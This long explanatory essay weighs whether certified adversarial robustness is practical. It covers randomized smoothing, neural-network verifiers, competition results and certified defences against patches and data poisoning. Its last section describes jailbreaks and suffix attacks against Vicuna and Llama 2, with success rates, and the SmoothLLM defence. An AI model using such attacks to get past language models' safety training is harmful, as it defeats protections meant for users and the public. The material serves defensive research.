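# Certified adversarial robustness: a practical route to safe AI or an academic dead end?

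## How a certificate is proved, and what the mathematics rules out

Certified adversarial robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that no small change to a model's input can alter its output. The field grew out of a weakness that became widely known around 2013 in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Someone can deliberately change a photograph's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, and make a neural network mislabel it with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows two well-known cases: a panda that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added, and a stop sign with stickers that any driver can still read but that can fool a network.

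The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked inputs until it learns to resist them. But testing a model against known attacks shows only whether those attacks fail. A model's empirical robustness is the share of test inputs it still gets right under the strongest attacks tried, and a better attack can later lower that figure. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that stronger attacks later broke most of the empirical defences in the literature.

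A certificate is meant to end this cycle. It is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated set around a given input. If the proof is right, even a better attack algorithm can't change the output while staying inside that set. The set is chosen based on the threat model, which states what changes an attacker is allowed to make.

Most of the literature measures changes with a norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A change to the image is another list of the same length. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the ordinary Euclidean length. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Both belong to the family of ℓp norms, which raise the entries, ignoring signs, to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root (ℓ∞ is the limit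 as p grows). The two norms can differ greatly for the same change. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can move one pixel value through the whole range of 255 levels, or a thousand values by about 8 levels each.

The certified radius of an input is the size of change, in a stated norm, up to which its certificate holds. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

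### Randomized smoothing

The first certificates for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, came from randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. The method turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often across copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added independently to every pixel value. Because the noise is much larger than a small adversarial change, the change has little effect on how often f gives each class.

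Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and the margin of the vote.

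The proof is easiest with two classes, where pB = 1 − pA and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Adding a fixed change δ to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f assigns at least a share pA of the original cloud to class A, so we look for the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on telling two distributions apart, this classifier assigns to A the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst-case classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and after the shift class A keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ.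 This probability stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Because the worst case is an actual classifier, nobody can improve the formula by analyzing the same information more cleverly. For any change longer than R, some f has the same two probabilities and a smoothed version that changes its answer. A real neural network is not linear, and its true robust radius may well be larger than R, but nobody can tell from the vote counts alone.

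Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA. Otherwise abstain.

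Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on pA is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹ of that is about 2.29, and R is about 1.15. If all 100,000 agree, R rises only to about 1.9. A classifier that never changed its answer would be robust at any distance, but 100,000 unanimous votes show only that pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. A million unanimous votes would raise R to about 2.2. The number of samples therefore puts a hard limit on the radius that can be certified, and that limit rises very slowly as samples are added.

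The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability. It also covers g itself, whereas a deployed system approximates g by drawing a modest number of samples per prediction. An attacker who brings the vote close to a tie can make that system abstain often, even inside the certified radius.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares, with a one-off statistical calibration to keep a high-probability guarantee. Step 4 also has a limitation that is easy to avoid in principle. It treats all the other classes as a single rival, so it certifies nothing when pA is a half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with a separate pB can still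 give a positive radius in that case, which matters most at high noise levels, where votes scatter over many classes.

Smoothing was attractive despite all this because its guarantees apply to any model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the bounds depend only on the class probability and the size of the change, not on the architecture or the input. The base classifier does have to recognise noisy pictures, so in practice people train it on them.

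### Bound propagation and α,β-CROWN

The main alternative computes with the network's weights directly. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property (for instance, that the right class outscores every other class) and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier also finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Faster methods tend to be sound but incomplete, and they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds.

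The best-known tool is α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A toy network can show how the tool's main parts work. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output is the first neuron minus the second, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds, say, 0.1.

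The crudest form of bound propagation carries an interval through each layer. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound does not account for both neurons having the same input x.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the neuron is "unstable", and the verifier encloses its graph between two straight lines. On this interval the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. If the verifier uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this reaches 1 at x = 1, and with α = 1 it reaches 1 at x = −1, so neither improves on the interval bound. With α = 0.5 the x cancels and the bound is 0.5 everywhere. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this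 choice of slope, called the α step. In a deep network the verifier starts from the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input, whose maximum or minimum over a box is easy to compute. Each unstable neuron has its own α, and the verifier tunes them all together with gradient steps. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

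A bound of 0.5 is still too loose to prove a bound of 0.1, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here it splits at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, both neurons equal x and the output is x − x = 0. When x < 0, both neurons equal 0, so the output is again 0. The bound is now exactly 0 in both cases, which completes the proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes splitting the input this way for control problems, where inputs have few dimensions and a GPU can handle tens of thousands of small boxes at once. Splitting the input works badly for images, which have thousands of dimensions, so the verifier splits on neurons instead. In one case a given ReLU's input is at least 0, and in the other it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case.

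Splitting neurons can create cases that no input satisfies. In the toy network, splitting both neurons gives four cases, one of which requires x ≥ 0 for the first neuron and x < 0 for the second. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use these two conditions to restrict x, so it maximises the output, x − 0 = x, over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and reports a bound of 1. No neurons remain to split, so the verifier cannot improve this bound, even though the case is empty. Xu and colleagues showed that this makes the whole procedure incomplete, and used a slower linear-programming solver to eliminate such cases.

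Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the conditions into the bound itself. In the contradictory case, the second neuron's condition is that −x is positive. Adding β times −x, for any β ≥ 0, never lowers the expression on inputs that meet the condition, so an upper bound stays an upper bound. The output is now at most x − βx = (1 − β)x, and β = 1 brings the bound down to 0. The β's are Lagrange multipliers, one per split, and the verifier tunes them by gradient steps along with the α's. As with α, any permitted value gives a sound bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a GPU can bound thousands of cases in parallel because the computation is still ordinary matrix arithmetic. Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold over branch and bound with linear programming. The current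 tool adds other techniques, such as cutting planes that tighten the bounds and branching rules for functions other than ReLU.

None of this removes the underlying difficulty, which is that a network with n ReLUs can require checking 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which could require about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. ReLUs can act as logic gates, so one can build a network that encodes a logical formula. Asking whether any input pushes the network's output past a threshold is then the same as asking whether any assignment makes the formula true. No known algorithm avoids exponential time on all such problems.

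NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and actual networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues finished their proofs because most ReLUs did not need a split. A verifier can also stop early and still return a sound bound, so the theorem does not rule out certifying large networks. But anyone who wants exact answers needs a network in which few unstable neurons affect the result, whether by luck or through training.

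A smaller caveat about these proofs is that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they are valid.

### What high dimension does to smoothing

Smoothing avoids the explosion in the number of cases because it does not analyze the network's weights. Its limitations come from the number of input values, d, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the most common norm in work on adversarial images.

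If each of an image's d values changes by at most ε, the total change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at R = 0.5. With d = 150,528, √d is about 388, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.0013, or about a third of one grey level out of 255. An 8-bit image cannot represent a change that small. A common benchmark attack can change each value by up to 8 levels. Certifying against it with an ℓ2 certificate requires a radius of about 12. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies were classified the same way, the noise would need a standard deviation σ above 3, which is more than three times the distance from black to white.

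Three papers in 2020 largely ruled out solving this problem by replacing the Gaussian noise, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise would suit other norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values. It proves that for p > 2 the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. The argument uses a base classifier whose output depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, since independent errors partly cancel, while an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd. The label flips once εd is a modest multiple of σ√d, which happens when ε is around σ/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, while uniform noise in a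 box does worse, with an ℓ∞ radius that falls as 1/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement of independence. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise distribution must overlap heavily with itself after any shift the attacker is allowed to make. They showed that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d on at least 99% of the pixel values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for large enough d the noise swamps the picture. They also found that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. Yang and colleagues went further and let the noise distribution vary freely from input to input. They required only that the smoothed classifier be able to distinguish two inputs that are far apart, and obtained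 the same 1/√d scaling.

The replies to these theorems dispute how much they cover. One reply goes back to Cohen and colleagues, who observed that a larger picture tolerates more noise. With noise of σ = 0.5, a 224 by 224 image is still easy to recognise, but a 56 by 56 version is hard to make out. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns the large picture into the small one and cuts the noise by a factor of 4, so σ can be 4 times higher at the larger size. √d is also 4 times higher, so the two effects cancel and the ℓ∞ radius is the same as at low resolution. This is a good answer to the worry that finer images make smoothing hopeless, because Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the noise destroys the picture depends on how redundant the picture is. But the radius is still small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the 56 by 56 image is an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.3 grey levels, far from 8.

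Another reply is that the theorems apply only to methods that use nothing but class probabilities under noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to an earlier algorithm that gathers more information about the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but takes 100 times as long to run. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also sample the base classifier under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that fit the first set of votes. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d. Dividing by √d would then give an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as d increases.

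In practice the gains have been smaller than that rate might suggest. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) improved the constants in the double-sampling bound and reports up to 6.4% more certified accuracy on ImageNet than its baseline. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two smaller ones, smooths both and combines the votes. This replaces the factor of 1/√d in a separate upper limit on the ℓ2 radius with 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. With equal halves the new factor is 2.8/√d, which improves the constant but not the rate. It is still possible in principle to get around the 2020 theorems, but these results do not make it feasible to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8 grey levels on full-size photographs.

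### A stable label can be a wrong one

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, but does not show that the present label is right. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a vote share of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula still gives each input a certified radius of about 0.34. A user may wrongly take a certificate, especially one with a large radius, as proof that the label is right.

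This trick doesn't affect certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels. But measuring certified accuracy requires a test set with known answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Suppose a clean photograph has a certified radius of 0.3, and an attacker makes a change of length 0.8 that moves it well into another class's region. The system may then certify the altered picture, under the wrong label, with a radius of 0.4. The original certificate still holds, because it never covered a change that large, but the user sees a wrong label with a guarantee attached.

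Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, and that showing radii to outsiders may even help attackers rule out places to search. Large certificates on clean inputs do force attackers to make larger changes to produce a certified forgery, because two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap. If the original picture has a radius of 0.3, an attacker who wants a radius of 0.4 on the false label must move the picture by at least 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. But the defender cannot work out this minimum from the altered picture, because the original's radius is no longer visible.

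## Benchmark results on image classifiers and small networks

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Testing took about 15 hours even though they used only 500 images, and that small sample leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points. Larger radii need stronger noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3.

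Predicting a class without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies instead of 100,000, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the model abstained on 12% of unaltered images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The next large gain came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they make good denoisers. One denoising step turns each noisy copy back into something like a photograph, which an ordinary classifier can label without being trained on noise. They used BEiT, a large model that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reuses and lists at 88.6% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to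 71%, 14 points above the previous best. At radius 3 it was only about 13%, compared with 12% in 2019, because that radius needs so much noise that little of the picture survives and the denoiser has to fill in the rest.

Researchers have kept this method and worked on its weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors set new ℓ2 records on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but it means the classifier can no longer be used off the shelf. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* tried five votes per prediction instead of one, which raised certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the predictions on easy images more unanimous, which increases the radius that smoothing can certify.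 Certification still takes a lot of computation, because each of the many noisy copies of an image must pass through a diffusion model and a large classifier, whereas Cohen and colleagues ran a single mid-sized network.

### Certified and adversarial training compared

Smoothing gives only tiny radii in the ℓ∞ norm because of the dimension effects already described. The clearest ℓ∞ comparison comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit is 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

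Certified training produces the best certifiable networks at this limit. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed changes and penalises the network when those bounds don't guarantee the right answer, so the network learns to be easy to verify as well as accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, which were used for one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. Their training method, MTL-IBP, combines a penalty on attacked images with a penalty on interval bounds. The benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified share, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have if every image that timed out were robust.

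| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
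| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Adversarial training gets much higher scores. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that MeanSparse leads the board on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% empirical robustness. Its empirical robustness is 40 points above the best certified figure in the table at the same limit.

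The certified 35.49% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while MeanSparse's 75.28% is an upper bound that a better attack may reduce. MeanSparse's true robust accuracy is between 0 and 75.28%, and nobody has a proof that narrows this range much.

Judging by the table, loose proofs explain little of the gap. At 8/255 the verifier settled all but 1.34% of the cases for CNN-7, so that network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. Certified training has produced a network that is less robust than MeanSparse appears to be, and much less accurate on ordinary pictures. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% on ordinary pictures, and MeanSparse trails it by about 6 points and CNN-7 by 42.

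Part of this may come from size, since CNN-7 is a small convolutional network and MeanSparse uses a much deeper one. But widening CNN-7 added half a point of standard accuracy at 8/255 and lost almost a point of certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2019, when an earlier form of certified training left many of a network's weights at exactly zero. Requiring tight bounds seems to use up much of a network's capacity.

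An attack designed for MeanSparse might lower its 75.28% accuracy, since AutoAttack runs the same procedure against every model. But to bring MeanSparse down to the certified accuracy, a new attack would have to succeed on more than half of the images that now withstand AutoAttack. MeanSparse is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the model most likely to resist attacks in practice, while anyone who needs a guarantee must accept a model that mislabels more than four in ten unaltered pictures.

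The tradeoff between standard and certified accuracy is better at 2/255, where CNN-7 has 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts, so the verifier does matter here, and the wide network could be the more robust of the two.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task, called an instance, has a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. They scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many instances from dominating the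 ranking.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks and that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%).

Second place surprisingly went to vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances and scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for the winner and 1,813.6 for PyRAT in third place. Most of its methods, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, were already in the literature, and Bak has worked on verifiers for years. Still, the result suggests that the labour of building a fast verifier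 is no longer much of an obstacle.

Complete verifiers have improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 questions about CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, within 100 seconds each. These questions were harder than average because the proposers had removed those that simple bound propagation could answer.

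But the total is weak evidence about large models. Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) come from a text benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 numbers as input, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even on these small networks, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of at most one grey level in only 123 of 200 instances.

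The only very large network is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. The attacker can change a single pixel in some instances and the whole image in others, so this result is not a certified accuracy and can't be compared with the figures for smoothing. On three traffic-sign networks with about one to two million parameters, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the instances.

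A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and participants have little reason to vote for problems their tools can't read or solve. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, which may have given it an advantage, but it made several of them hard on purpose and vibecheck beat it on two of them. Because the benchmarks reflect what verifiers can attempt and change from year to year, the share of solved instances can't be used to measure progress. The organisers list fixed benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for the future.

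The six certifiably trained networks are a harder test, even though they are small and were trained to be verifiable. Verification reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer in 2,994 of 60,000 cases, and the timeout rate was 14.33% for the wide network at 2/255. The timeouts alone used about 830 hours of computing. The organisers drew a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks, weighted towards slow cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

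All of these results concern local robustness, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a system in use must certify each new input separately. Global robustness would cover all inputs at once, but the verifier then has to reason about every pair of nearby inputs at the same time. No classifier that uses more than one label can be globally robust in the literal sense, because two inputs just either side of a boundary get different labels. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that nearby inputs get the same label whenever the network is confident about both. Its tool follows the two inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them. The tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous best global tool and thousands of neurons or more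 for local verifiers.

### Wrong verdicts

Everything above assumes that the reported proofs are correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists is far harder. In the competition, false proofs are mostly caught when another tool finds a counterexample.

The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck and four other tools had none. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often tools "prove" something untrue. The scoring limits the penalty for errors because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. NeuralSAT came fourth despite its 94 errors, 86 of which were on one benchmark.

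The competition can establish little when tools disagree and there is no counterexample, as the vision transformer results show. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported all 200 instances as proved and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have found a better method for this kind of network, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

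SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the worst outputs and declares a property proved if it finds no violation. Its author acknowledges that this is unsound. Yet it earned credit for 204 such "proofs" and only two penalties, because on easy benchmarks a property usually does hold when a careful search finds no violation.

Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. One turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, so the organisers know the correct verdicts in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, proved 14 other instances and gave one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results. Even a single error in more than 3,000 answers, though a good record for software, is odd for a tool that is supposed to produce mathematical proofs.

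Rounding also complicated the scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original problem and the other about a slightly enlarged one. Since 2026 the input must meet the limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring consistent, but the proofs still assume exact arithmetic while computers round. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

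The long-term remedy, which the organisers name as a goal, is for verifiers to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. This would help most with tools such as vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote in two months, because nobody would need to trust that code.

### Patches, poisoned data and rotations

Norm bounds are mathematically convenient, but an attacker in the physical world is more likely to use a printed sticker. Such an adversarial patch can contain any pattern, so its norm can be very large, but it covers only a small part of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against patches with a set of masks, at least one of which fully covers the patch wherever it lies. The defender classifies the image under each mask. If the predictions differ, the defender adds a second mask to each image with a minority label to check whether that label is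 stable. An image is certified if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, because some of those pairs include a mask that hides the patch completely. On ImageNet, the method kept 83.9% standard accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, or about 32 by 32 pixels. This is a strong result against a realistic attack, and the method works with large, ordinary classifiers.

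Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds bad examples to the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training set into many separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An inserted example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading class is ahead by 21 votes, ten inserted examples can't overturn it, since each one narrows the lead by at most two. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the method tolerated more than 500 insertions for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the figure was nine. Models trained on small parts of CIFAR-10 are weak and often disagree, which leaves narrow majorities.

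Semantic changes, such as rotating an object or moving the camera, alter almost every pixel but not the content. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes. For each movement, the verifier receives each pixel's lowest and highest values and must prove that the label holds for every combination of values in those ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 instances and found counterexamples for six. But the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about 0.00025 of a degree. The ranges also include many images that no camera position could produce, and with larger movements these would soon make a proof impossible.

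Smoothing works for far larger rotations. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) sampled many angles, bounded how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles, and used smoothing to cover the gaps. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. A generative model can also produce the changes. In a competition benchmark of this kind, which used slanted handwritten digits, six tools settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. Those proofs cover only the slants the model can generate.

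### Changes that alter the true label

A certificate becomes harmful if the correct label changes within the certified set. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used an MNIST classifier with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, which lets every pixel change by 40% of the range from black to white. Within that limit, they altered digits until people read them as a different digit. Because the classifier kept the original label, as certified, it agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and only 12% of those altered by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

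The experiment shows that a larger certified radius isn't always better. On MNIST, researchers had used a radius large enough to change which digit a person sees, so a model with perfect certified accuracy at that radius would have to misclassify many of the altered images. The experiment doesn't discredit certificates at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels rarely affects what a person sees.

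## Experiments on large language models

The classifiers discussed so far take a fixed-size input and choose from a short list of answers. A large language model reads text of any length and replies with more text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies partway between two others. Gaussian noise can therefore make a small change to a photograph but not to a sentence, where swapping a single token can reverse the meaning.

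The attacker also has more freedom. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign wants drivers to still see a stop sign, but a person seeking a chatbot's help with a crime doesn't need to hide the changes to the request, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The attacker can add more text than the request contained or rewrite it entirely. Researchers call a prompt a jailbreak if it gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse.

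It is also unclear what a proof should establish. A verifier can check whether one class scores higher than another, but nobody has a formula for "harmful output". In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) assume a function that returns 1 for an objectionable reply and 0 otherwise. In practice this function, called a judge, is a list of key phrases, another model or a human reader, and it makes mistakes. When a model replied that a garbled question made no sense, several automatic judges counted the reply as a jailbreak.

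Most certificates for language models cover only a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the model answers. They guarantee that certain edits to a prompt can't change the filter's label, but they don't guarantee anything about what the model will write once a prompt gets through.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomized smoothing to the model's replies. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and has the judge label the replies. It then returns a reply whose label matches the majority.

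The method exploits a weakness in attacks that append a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that these suffixes usually stop working when a few characters change. With more than six copies per prompt, the method cut the success rate of a well-known suffix attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models, to below 1% on both.

If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, independently of the others, the vote resists with probability

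P = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, at least 6 must resist. The probability of this is about 0.99 at α = 0.8 but only about 0.25 at α = 0.4. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome, so it lowers robustness when most copies are vulnerable.

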